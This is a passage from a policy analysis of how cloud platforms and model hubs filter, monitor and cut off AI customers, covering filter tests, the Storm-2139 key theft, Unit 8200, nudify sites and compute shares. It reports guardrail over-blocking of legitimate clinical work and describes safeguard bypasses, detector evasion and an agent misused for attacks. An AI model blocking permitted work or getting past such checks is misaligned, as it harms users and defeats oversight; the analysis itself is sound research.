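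Google has a similar category, called "Advanced AI", for other developers' models. It includes all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, as well as OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google keeps a log of every prompt to these models and every answer for up to 30 days, and somebody with authority to bind the customer must accept a safety addendum before the customer can use them. Recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models fall under the addendum only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

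Ordinary Gemini models do not have this requirement, so Google monitors users of its rivals' strongest models more closely than users of most of its own. This gives customers who dislike logging an incentive to choose Gemini. At least part of the difference comes from developers' demands rather than favouritism, since Anthropic also requires 30-day storage on Bedrock. On its own service, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. It would then keep their messages in encrypted logs that human reviewers could not read unless the law required it.

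Some models also have restrictions on who can use them. On Foundry, Microsoft lets Anthropic alone decide who gets access to Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic gives priority to defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 has additional classifiers that can refuse requests in areas with both harmless and harmful uses. During Fable 5's preview, pay-as-you-go customers started with a quota of zero requests a minute, so they had to apply for capacity before sending any prompts.

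### Whose rules apply to a resold model?

Customers who buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock have obligations to both Anthropic, which is the seller, and AWS, which bills them. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires them to accept Anthropic's usage policy and cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and what they are doing. Anthropic can suspend customers if it reasonably believes they have broken its rules. AWS may also check for violations of its own acceptable-use policy and Anthropic's.

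Anthropic's right to suspend Bedrock customers is of limited use because Anthropic does not see their messages. The AWS service terms allow AWS to share other information about how customers use a model, but AWS is still likely to notice abuse first, and it has to apply a policy that Anthropic wrote. AWS itself sells the Qwen models on Bedrock and is solely responsible for dealing with their abuse, and the extra terms for these models are mostly Alibaba's open licences.

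AWS also sells access to Claude through Claude Platform on AWS. Customers pay through their AWS account, but Anthropic processes their data outside AWS, under its own terms. A purchasing department might easily confuse the two products, although different companies see the data.

| Route to Claude Fable 5 | Who receives prompts and answers for safety review? |
|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS; Anthropic does not receive them |
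| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Google's platform | Google, and the customer must agree to share them with Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, which operates the model |

These differences are partly the result of bargaining. When Fable 5 appeared on Bedrock on 9 June 2026, customers had to let their data go from AWS to Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that this removed the main reason for buying Claude from Amazon. InfoQ (2026) reported that a US export-control directive led to the model's withdrawal three days after its release. AWS now does the review itself.

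In September Anthropic went further and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers and the three large clouds. The announcement followed what *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes as pushback from business customers. A customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send any alerts to the customer, without requiring Anthropic's employees to read anything.

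The scheme was due to reach customers in stages from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention, though on AWS this covered only internal use until 31 December, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, HKU SPACE's copy of Amazon's announcement.

This arrangement should work well when an outsider steals a bank's password or an employee misuses the bank's account, because the bank wants to know. It would fail if the customer were the attacker, because the alert would go to the customer. Its safety therefore depends heavily on which customers are eligible.

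Customers can also get OpenAI's models in several ways. On Microsoft's Foundry, only Microsoft monitors the messages. On Google's platform, the addendum allows both Google and the models' developers to use automated tools on the logged data. A customer that moves from Foundry to Google's platform therefore changes who may search its prompts, even if it keeps using the same OpenAI model.

### How well do the filters work?

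Amazon advertises that its guardrails help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. "Up to" could mean that 88% is the result for the best category or the strictest setting.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, made a more useful comparison. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (2025) tested the filters of three large cloud platforms, which it did not name, at strict settings. The team sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 prompts designed to get past safeguards. The first platform's input filter blocked about 53% of the hostile prompts and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The second blocked about 91% and 0.6%. The third blocked about 92% of the hostile prompts but also 13.1% of the harmless ones, often ordinary requests to review code. The output filters caught very little, partly because the models had already refused.

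At those rates, if a chatbot received 10,000 messages a day, ten of them hostile, the first platform's filter would block about five hostile messages and ten harmless ones. The second would block nine hostile messages and 60 harmless ones, and the third nine and about 1,300. Most of the messages each filter blocked would be harmless. But the third would block far more harmless messages than the second while stopping almost no additional attacks, so a filter can stop most attacks without blocking so many harmless messages.

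The test used a small sample of hostile prompts, and the company that ran it sells its own AI security products, so it has an interest in finding gaps in the clouds' filters. The platforms' default settings would have performed worse than this test suggests, since some platforms leave their filters off by default.

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025), Hackett, Birch and colleagues tested six detection systems, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. Disguised versions of known attacks evaded some detectors up to 100% of the time. This suggests that a default filter mainly stops people who do not try very hard to get past it. The tested systems detect attempts to manipulate a model, however, so the result is little evidence of how well Microsoft's filters recognise violence or hate.

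Safeguards that developers build around their own models seem to be improving faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has examined. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Experts needed about ten minutes to get general access to forbidden biological information from the first, and more than seven hours for the second. A cloud platform can benefit from this work when it sells a closed model with its safeguards in place, but not when it serves an open-weight model that somebody has retrained to stop refusing requests.

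### Strong defaults or customer choice?

The main argument for switching protections on from the start is that people tend to leave settings alone. Some evidence comes from cloud security. Weinert (2022), a Microsoft executive, wrote in *Raising the Baseline Security for All Organizations in the World* that most customers kept the company's default sign-in protections, and that these customers had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers overall. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and a second sign-in step is less annoying than a filter that blocks real work. Still, if most deployers keep the defaults, Google's decision to leave its adjustable filters off affects many more conversations than any one customer's choice.

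Small deployers also benefit most from the platform's judgement. The furniture retailer is unlikely to know which severity level suits a chatbot about deliveries, and almost nothing its customers legitimately ask would trigger a medium filter. A platform can build and test one filter for thousands of such businesses. It also sees attacks on all of them, so it can respond to a new trick before most customers have heard of it.

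The retailer's needs are simple, but other customers work with disturbing material every day. AWS gives the examples of police analysts who read threats and health workers who process notes about people in crisis. These people may need the model to handle the very words that trigger a filter. Müller (2025) complained on Microsoft's forum that the self-harm filter was blocking transcripts of psychiatric sessions, although only licensed clinicians used the system and the patients had agreed. Microsoft's support team had forwarded a request for an exception, but nothing had changed. Mujtaba (2026) reported that harmless prompts were being blocked even at the most permissive setting customers can choose without approval. Individual complaints cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show who is affected when a filter blocks legitimate work.

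Storing and reading messages also raises privacy objections. Legal duties may prevent lawyers, banks and hospitals from giving a cloud company's staff access to their files. A consultant quoted by InfoQ said that a large Dutch bank did not let its employees use Claude through Foundry because data could leave Microsoft's cloud. If a safeguard drives such a customer to run an open-weight model on its own servers, the platform can no longer protect that customer.

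A cloud platform can let customers opt out of filters and monitoring separately. A psychiatric clinic needs to switch off the self-harm filter but could accept automated monitoring for stolen passwords. A bank may refuse to let outsiders read its messages while keeping every filter on. Microsoft already has customers apply separately for the two exceptions, which is a better design than a single switch for "safety".

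The case for strong defaults is therefore persuasive when filters raise few false alarms and customers with a good reason can change the settings quickly. Microsoft comes closest to this, but its restriction to managed customers and special programmes is hard to defend on safety grounds alone. A two-person clinic can prove that its doctors are licensed as easily as a hospital chain can, but it is less likely to have a Microsoft account manager.

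## When have platforms cut customers off or removed models?

When filters and monitoring are not enough, a cloud company can cut a customer off. Their contract, including the acceptable-use policy, gives the company that right.

### What the contracts forbid

AWS's general policy bans illegal and fraudulent activity, violations of other people's rights, encouragement of violence, child abuse material, hacking and spam. Google's and Microsoft's policies are similar. All three have added separate rules for AI. AWS, for example, forbids customers from using its AI services for intentional disinformation, sexual images of people who have not consented, or weapons that kill without human authorisation or control. Microsoft's AI code of conduct requires human oversight and access controls and prohibits uses such as mass surveillance of civilians, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External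 Investigation and Follow Up*.

Cloud companies' AI rules mainly cover the AI services they sell. A customer who rents chips to run its own model comes mostly under the general policy. That policy allows a cloud company to ban a fraud gang, but it hardly covers a company that legally trains a dangerous model.

The contracts differ more in how the company can respond. AWS can suspend a customer immediately by giving notice. Google normally gives the customer 24 hours to correct a violation first. Microsoft promises to suspend only as much of the service as is reasonably necessary, and to give notice unless it has to act immediately.

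AWS's best-known removal of a customer did not involve AI. In the weeks before January 2021, AWS sent Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Four days after a mob attacked the US Capitol that January, AWS suspended the whole site with little more than a day's notice. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach, but a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler was back online about five weeks later with a smaller host. AWS had known about the posts before the riot, so the public reaction to the riot was the new factor in January.

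### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

Microsoft itself detected one of the clearest cases of AI misuse, by a group it calls Storm-2139. The group collected access keys that customers had accidentally exposed on public websites and used them to get into those customers' AI accounts. It then altered the services to bypass their safeguards and sold access to others. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* adds that buyers received detailed instructions for making sexual images, often of celebrities.

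Microsoft discovered the misuse of the keys in July 2024, according to its original complaint. It cut off the group's access, sued in December and obtained a court order to seize a website the group used. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) named four developers of the group's tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

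This case is weaker evidence of how Microsoft polices its own customers. The group had broken into other people's accounts, which gave Microsoft a commercial reason to act as well as a safety one. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies on laws against hacking, bypassing copy protection and misusing trademarks, none of which depends on harm to the women in the images. The remedy was also unusual, because closing the account of a customer whose key was stolen would have punished a victim. If the furniture retailer's key had been among those stolen, Microsoft would have had to replace the key instead.

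### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft had a dispute with a paying customer, Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. From 2022 the unit reportedly used Azure to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarises press reports that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025.

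Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military, and in May 2025 it said that, based on what it knew, it had kept to its human-rights commitments. *The Guardian* and the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published their findings about the phone calls on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and said its standard terms prohibited such use. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

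*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith's message to staff, says that the reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and other messages. They did not open any of the military's files. Microsoft's records supported parts of the press report by showing that the ministry used AI services and how much storage it used in the Netherlands. Smith also thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

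At least some of this evidence must have existed before the article appeared. A cloud company bills for storage, so it knows when a customer's files grow to thousands of terabytes. But Microsoft could not have known from the size alone that the files held phone calls, because a large archive could also hold satellite pictures or medical scans. The journalists' sources supplied an explanation that Microsoft could then compare with its records.

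The suspension may have done little to stop the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to AWS, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to a request for comment. Unnamed military officials told Israeli media that they had backed up the data and that the suspension had not damaged operations. They had an interest in playing down the effect, but the seven weeks before the suspension were ample time to copy the files.

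The consequences inside Microsoft were more lasting. In May 2026 the general manager of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation into its work with the defence ministry, and Microsoft placed the office under its French management, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft has also promised to review national-security contracts more closely before signing them, and has opened a channel for employees to anonymously report suspected misuse of its technology.

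Berger welcomes a check on surveillance that courts and governments often fail to provide, but warns that if companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies may stop relying on foreign clouds, and the companies would then lose their influence. Berger therefore wants companies to publish clear rules in advance about what they will not support.

### The companies behind "nudify" sites

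"Nudify" sites use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, usually of a woman who has not agreed to it. In July 2025 the publication Indicator reviewed 85 of them. Lakatos reports in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and that 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Amazon told *WIRED* that it reviews reports of violations quickly and disables prohibited content, but this process depends on someone reporting the site first.

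Months later, other researchers found many such sites using large infrastructure companies. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online harms, surveyed 181 sites with more than 40 million monthly visitors between them. Cloudflare served 104 of these sites, and the web-hosting company Vercel served 28. The two studies used different samples, so comparing them cannot show whether Cloudflare's share rose or fell. Traffic to ten leading sites tracked by Indicator was 4% higher in October 2025 than six months earlier, according to its *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).

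ISD stresses that it has no evidence that the infrastructure companies know about these customers. But Amazon and Cloudflare have had public notice of the general problem since July 2025, though not necessarily of each site. In April 2026, US senator Jon Ossoff asked Amazon to say within a month how many nudify apps it had found through its own checks, how many reports it had received, and what it had done about them (Ossoff 2026).

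Both studies mostly identify who delivers the web pages. The model that makes the images may run on chips rented from another company, and a web page's source code may not show this. If Cloudflare dropped a site, the site would lose its protection from attacks and load somewhat more slowly, but the image generator could keep working.

The site could also return quickly, because operators use standard software that they can move to a new host, and many run several sites at once. Among 28 sites that ISD examined closely, matching browser icons alone linked at least 12 groups of sites that seemed to have common owners. A host could use the same clues to close a whole group together. Ten sites also shared one Vercel address, but this is weaker evidence because hosting companies often put unrelated customers behind the same address.

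### Image models that the platform runs itself

A company that operates an image model has more direct control. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI, to undress women in photographs. After an international outcry, X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and introduced blocks against undressing edits on 14 January. ISD found that users still posted more than 33,000 such requests in February, but that Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them. Older images were still online in late March.

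Hugging Face also has this kind of control over Spaces, its service for hosting AI apps that visitors use in a browser. The non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces in June 2026 for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), using an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman. Seven removed her top when asked in a single plain sentence, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026). *WIRED* reported the results on 28 July, and two days later the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) raised them with the company in a letter.

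Nine apps are a small sample, but they were among the most visible on the site, and Hugging Face could have run the same test in an afternoon. When the company switches off a Space, visitors can no longer use it, whereas copies of a model that people have already downloaded keep working.

### How model hubs moderate

Hubs developed most of their rules in response to scandals. In 2022 a researcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from an internet forum known for racism, used it to post about 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as "GPT-4chan". Hugging Face had no content policy that covered it. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how the company's chief executive intervened after three days, first offering to keep the model online with more warnings and without the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. Staff later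 blocked access completely because they could not find a way to limit the model to research use.

Under its later policy, Hugging Face considers where a model came from, how its author handles it and how people have used it. If a model is borderline, the company can reduce its visibility, ask the author to restrict access, disable the browser demonstration or require a label marking the model as unsuitable for some audiences.

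Access forms often do little to stop misuse. Gorwa and Veale found that model hubs did not verify the contact details people entered, and suggested the forms could amount to "friction theatre". A form can still make people accept a licence explicitly, which strengthens a later legal claim. Meta went further with its Llama 2 models by giving Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses.

Licences can also lead to odd decisions. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing, because the licence of software it relied on banned political uses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site still hosted similar models of President Joe Biden. A hub that enforces every licence on its site must apply rules written by thousands of different people, including some rules that forbid ordinary satire. Microsoft's code-hosting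 site, GitHub, received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide.

### Civitai and the copies

Civitai, a hub for image models, shows how hard it is to undo a model's release. Many of its files are LoRAs, small add-ons that teach a general image model to reproduce a particular face or style. A LoRA of a private person may need only a handful of photographs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since late 2022, an average of more than 400 each. Users could also offer rewards for new content, and 86% of the requests for deepfakes in one study sought LoRAs, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*. A LoRA lets its buyer make many images rather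 than receive a single finished picture, and moderation is harder because the buyer can make them elsewhere.

Civitai began with almost no moderation and published detailed rules in mid-2023. It banned sexual images of real people, scanned uploaded pictures with Amazon's image-recognition service, and promised human review of new images made with models marked as showing a real person. But Gorwa and Veale point out that the review depended largely on uploaders marking their own models, so somebody who planned to break the rules could leave the label off.

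Civitai's image generator ran through a company called OctoML, which used AWS servers. OctoML's executives noticed the problem before the press did. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that they had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". The two companies introduced stricter measures only after 404 Media, a technology news site, published its investigation.

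Payment companies forced a bigger change at Civitai, where they had more effect than years of complaints. The site lost its card processor in May 2025, and card payments were due to stop on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site banned all models of real people that month, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws.

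Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinić had collected data on more than 230,000 of its models for *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (2026), and they kept a list of the deleted ones. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used this list to trace more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Users had organised on the chat service Discord to save the models before the ban, and some shared software that moved them in batches. On Hugging Face the files had names such as "Test model", and a separate website listed which celebrity each file reproduced. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still there more than a week after 404 Media's report.

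A hub cannot recall downloaded copies, so their owners can run them offline, change them or upload them to another hub. Civitai sold private storage, called Vault, that let users keep a model after the site had deleted it. Hubs could still make re-uploading less convenient by sharing the hashes of removed files and checking new uploads against them. The archivists' website could look up a model by its Civitai hash, which suggests that many of the files had not changed. A tiny change to a file would defeat the check, but many people would not bother to make one.

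Removal may therefore work best against casual users, since somebody who once found a celebrity's model by searching for her name now needs to know about the archive. It gives little protection to a woman whose former partner already has the file.

### Who notices first?

| Case | Who raised the alarm? | How long did action take? | What happened next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, 2021 | AWS had flagged posts; the Capitol riot made them urgent | Four days after the riot | Parler found another host |
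| Storm-2139, 2024 | Microsoft | About five months to a lawsuit; access ended earlier | Microsoft named four developers |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Journalists | 50 days | The unit had reportedly moved its data |
| Civitai's models of real people, 2025 | Journalists and researchers, then payment companies | Almost two years after 404 Media's first major investigation | Users copied thousands of models to Hugging Face |
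| Grok's undressing edits, 2026 | Users and journalists | Days to weeks | Requests continued, but Grok appeared to refuse them |

Outsiders first reported the misuse in most of these cases, which is evidence that platforms often fail to find serious misuse, or to act on it, until somebody else exposes it. The cases don't prove that outsiders discover most misuse, because a case that begins in the press is public from the start, while a platform that quietly closes an account has little reason to announce it. Microsoft's routine abuse monitoring, for example, may stop many customers nobody hears about.

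Companies clearly caught the misuse themselves in two cases, both involving services that handled the requests. One was Storm-2139. In the other, Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. It banned the accounts as it identified them and mapped the operation over about ten days. Anthropic was both the developer and the host, so the case does not show that a cloud company serving somebody else's agent would have noticed.

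Exposure doesn't always lead to quick action. Hugging Face left the celebrity models up after press reports. Apple and Google seem to have removed nudify apps from their app stores' search results between March and June 2026, after researchers had repeatedly flagged them. Public embarrassment, a threat to revenue and new laws often came at the same time, so it is difficult to tell which of them led a company to act.

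### The promise not to look

Cloud companies say they depend on outside reports because they have promised not to read customers' content. Microsoft treats this promise as a principle equal to its ban on mass surveillance. Breaking it would drive away customers with confidential data, and a government could use any routine inspections to spy on dissidents.

This explains the Unit 8200 case fairly well, because the recordings were private, but it explains the nudify sites much less well. Their operators advertise to the public, so an employee of the hosting company could see what they sell by visiting the home page. Anyone can also open and test a public Space on Hugging Face. The obstacles here are the number of customers, the cost of checking them, and the worry about infrastructure companies judging legal content.

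In its review, Microsoft also found a way to investigate private use without breaking the promise. A cloud company can check contracts, bills and its own staff's emails when it has a specific reason for suspicion. It could do this before a newspaper contacts it, for instance when a military customer's storage grows far beyond what the contract describes. Microsoft's promised reviews of sensitive projects might reveal such warning signs, but the company has not said how often the reviews will lead it to suspend service.

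### Figures and appeals

Outsiders can't easily measure how well the large cloud companies enforce their rules. These companies don't appear to publish regular counts of the AI customers they have warned, suspended or reinstated. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small hosting companies to publish yearly figures on the content they restrict, but those figures need not separate AI customers from other customers. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed.

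Hubs are more open about outside requests. GitHub publishes the full text of government takedown demands, and Hugging Face keeps a public list, which contained ten requests in November 2023. However, Hugging Face at first redacted the request about the Xi model, and it removed a related model, named after Winnie the Pooh, although the list shows no request for it.

A suspended customer's chance to object depends heavily on who it is. Microsoft discussed its decision with the Israeli defence ministry and let it submit evidence that the ministry's use was permitted. Smaller customers can usually reply to an email, but the company that suspended them also judges the reply. A lawsuit is slow, and a judge may find that the contract allowed the suspension, as happened with Parler. EU law gives customers more protection, especially users of hubs.

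GitHub has offered developers more help than most platforms. In 2020 it removed a popular video-downloading program after a complaint from the music industry, restored it after legal advice and a public outcry, and set up a $1 million fund to defend other developers against similar claims. But developers who use the formal US procedure to contest a removal must give their real names, which can expose those who were anonymous to lawsuits.

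Hugging Face let the maker of GPT-4chan defend the model on a public discussion page, where other users could also object to the ban. When it removed the Xi models, it deleted their discussion pages as well.

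## How much AI work would escape duties placed on cloud platforms?

A cloud platform can check, monitor or disconnect only the customers who use its machines or services. Nobody publishes a figure for how much AI work runs elsewhere, but recent estimates of who owns and who uses the world's AI chips allow a rough calculation.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By its count, chipmakers had by then sold chips with the combined peak speed of about 20 million Nvidia H100s.

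These companies do not rent out all of their AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has no cloud division. About half of Google's AI computing goes to Google Cloud, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That half includes running Gemini for business customers, where Google is both developer and host.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated how much capacity was left for ordinary customers. King subtracted the chips of companies without a cloud business, sales to China and the capacity set aside for leading American developers from the 20 million, which left about 9 million. Adding the 2.9 million that OpenAI and Anthropic were renting gives roughly 12 million, or 60% of the total. The true share is probably lower, because King treats the 9 million as an upper limit. On these figures, duties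 on every cloud company outside China would miss at least 40% of the world's capacity.

Much of that 40% has little to do with the dangers that safety rules are meant to address. In mid-2025, for example, Meta was using about half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users.

### Developers that own their data centres

The situation is different for the developers of the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025.

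| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | Whose machines? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly Microsoft's, Oracle's and CoreWeave's |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mostly Amazon's and Google's |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing, account for 48% of the computing that these five developers use, so separate companies host about half of the total. The estimate for Google DeepMind is especially uncertain. The rented share would be 53% at the low end of that estimate's range and 41% at the high end.

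xAI built its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres in Memphis for its own models. When it trains a model there, no separate company stands between it and the state, so nobody else has a bill to compare with its claims or a contract to end. But in 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. A rule for compute providers that had not applied to those chips would now apply to them, although they had not moved.

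The share of AI computing done on rented hardware is probably growing. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. The trend could reverse, because both companies are reportedly interested in owning more of their hardware.

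Heim and colleagues would close this gap by treating a company's use of its own computing as a cloud service, so that Google would have the same duties towards Google DeepMind as towards an outside customer. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could monitor and keep records of their own AI computing, though they leave the details to further research.

This would give a regulator records to request, but they would be weaker evidence than a cloud bill. A bill is reliable partly because the customer won't pay for chips it didn't use and the provider won't give them away. Google and its own laboratory don't have these opposing interests, so the regulator would have to inspect the records itself or measure the building's power use from outside. It would then in effect be regulating the developer, and with only a handful of well-known companies to cover, it would be simpler to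 do that openly.

### Neoclouds and chip marketplaces

A law could also fail by naming only the largest clouds. In the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products and other customers bought $47.5 billion, or 44%. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) describes the other customers as neoclouds and frontier developers. Their share of all new AI chips is smaller than 44%, because hyperscalers also install chips they design themselves, such as Google's TPUs.

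There is little public evidence for or against the common assumption that neoclouds check customers less carefully. One example points against it. Nanos, Nishball and Patel could not test the on-demand service of the Singapore company Bitdeer for *ClusterMAX 2.0*, their comparison of companies that rent out AI chips, because its identity checks stopped them from renting a single chip. They were using their real names, and a criminal with a convincing false identity might have passed the checks more easily.

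Duties are harder to apply to chip marketplaces, which match people who have spare chips with people who want to rent them. The marketplace may not own the machines, and the owner may know nothing about the renter. Many of the offers are for single servers, which are too small to train a frontier model but good enough for the fraud gang's open-weight model.

A legal duty could depend on how much capacity a customer rents, regardless of the supplier's size. The law could also require the company that deals with the final user to do the checking, and that company would usually be the marketplace. Neither change would help much with the gang's single server.

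### Foreign and Chinese clouds

Most AI chips are still in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China. An American law could therefore cover most of the world's data-centre capacity without foreign governments' help, if it also covered companies' internal use.

The remaining 18% is enough to supply a determined customer. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. The Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Tan thinks Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States but probably prefer other countries because American authorities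 can gather intelligence more easily at home.

King's most likely estimate for Chinese rentals is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, if press reports are accurate. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimate about a million. Smuggling may be just as important. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. US export law has restricted larger rentals abroad since November 2026, which makes smuggled chips more attractive to Chinese developers.

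Chinese cloud companies offer another way around American rules. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. Those figures cover data centres of every kind, so they overstate how close China is in AI computing. Tan notes that Chinese providers have a severe shortage of AI chips to offer abroad. For now, a foreign customer would have trouble renting enough chips to train a frontier model, but could easily rent enough to run a smaller one.

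Chinese cybersecurity law already requires online services to verify many of their users' real names, so customers of a Chinese cloud are not necessarily anonymous. Authorities in Beijing can access these records, but a regulator in Washington or Brussels could not count on seeing them.

The main counter-measure is American control over the chips that foreign data centres have to keep buying. Tan warns that the cost of checking customers could eventually push foreign owners towards Chinese chips, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security already struggles to enforce its hardware rules. Tan therefore suggests focusing on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, with an audit when a renter passes a certain amount of computing. That would keep costs down for most data centres but miss dangerous customers with no connection to a listed company.

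### Work spread over several providers or sites

A customer that rents from several providers may stay below the threshold at each, as the fictional Corvane could have done. Tan adds that buyers can use shell companies to make the contracts look unrelated.

Renting from several cloud providers is not in itself suspicious. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX. Developers do this because no single supplier has enough chips and because competition gets them better prices. As a result, no provider can work out from its own records how much computing even a famous customer uses in total. Someone has to add up the figures from all of them, and the total would still miss computing rented through a shell company unless the providers had correctly traced its owners.

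New distributed training methods could make splitting easier because sites exchange results less often and so do not need fast connections between them. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights this way, using machines on three continents supplied by 30 contributors. Training on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb, less than a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

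Distributed training may let a developer combine enough scattered chips for frontier training, but, as Chip Briefing's newsletter *Weekly* (2026) points out, it does not create new ones. It is therefore more useful to someone who already has access to many small clusters than to someone with very few chips.

Whether a developer can avoid a rule by spreading chips across several sites depends on what the rule measures. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large clusters only if the machines were in a single data centre, so a developer with the same number of chips at five sites might have had nothing to report. The November export rule counts sites together only if an operator has linked them. A threshold for the total computing used to train a model applies wherever the chips are, so it is the hardest of these rules to avoid by moving chips, but it is also the hardest for any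 one provider to check.

### Open-weight models on private machines

Platform duties have no effect when people run a downloaded model on their own hardware. Even if a hub removes the model, existing copies stay in use.

The risk has grown as the models have improved. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues summarise, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Customer checks aimed at frontier-scale computing would not catch spending this small.

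Some people who use open-weight models still do so through the cloud. The largest models need a server with several expensive chips, and many people would rather pay a managed model service by the token. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. When a platform serves the model, it still handles the prompts and can apply filters. There is no reliable count of how much open-weight use happens on private machines.

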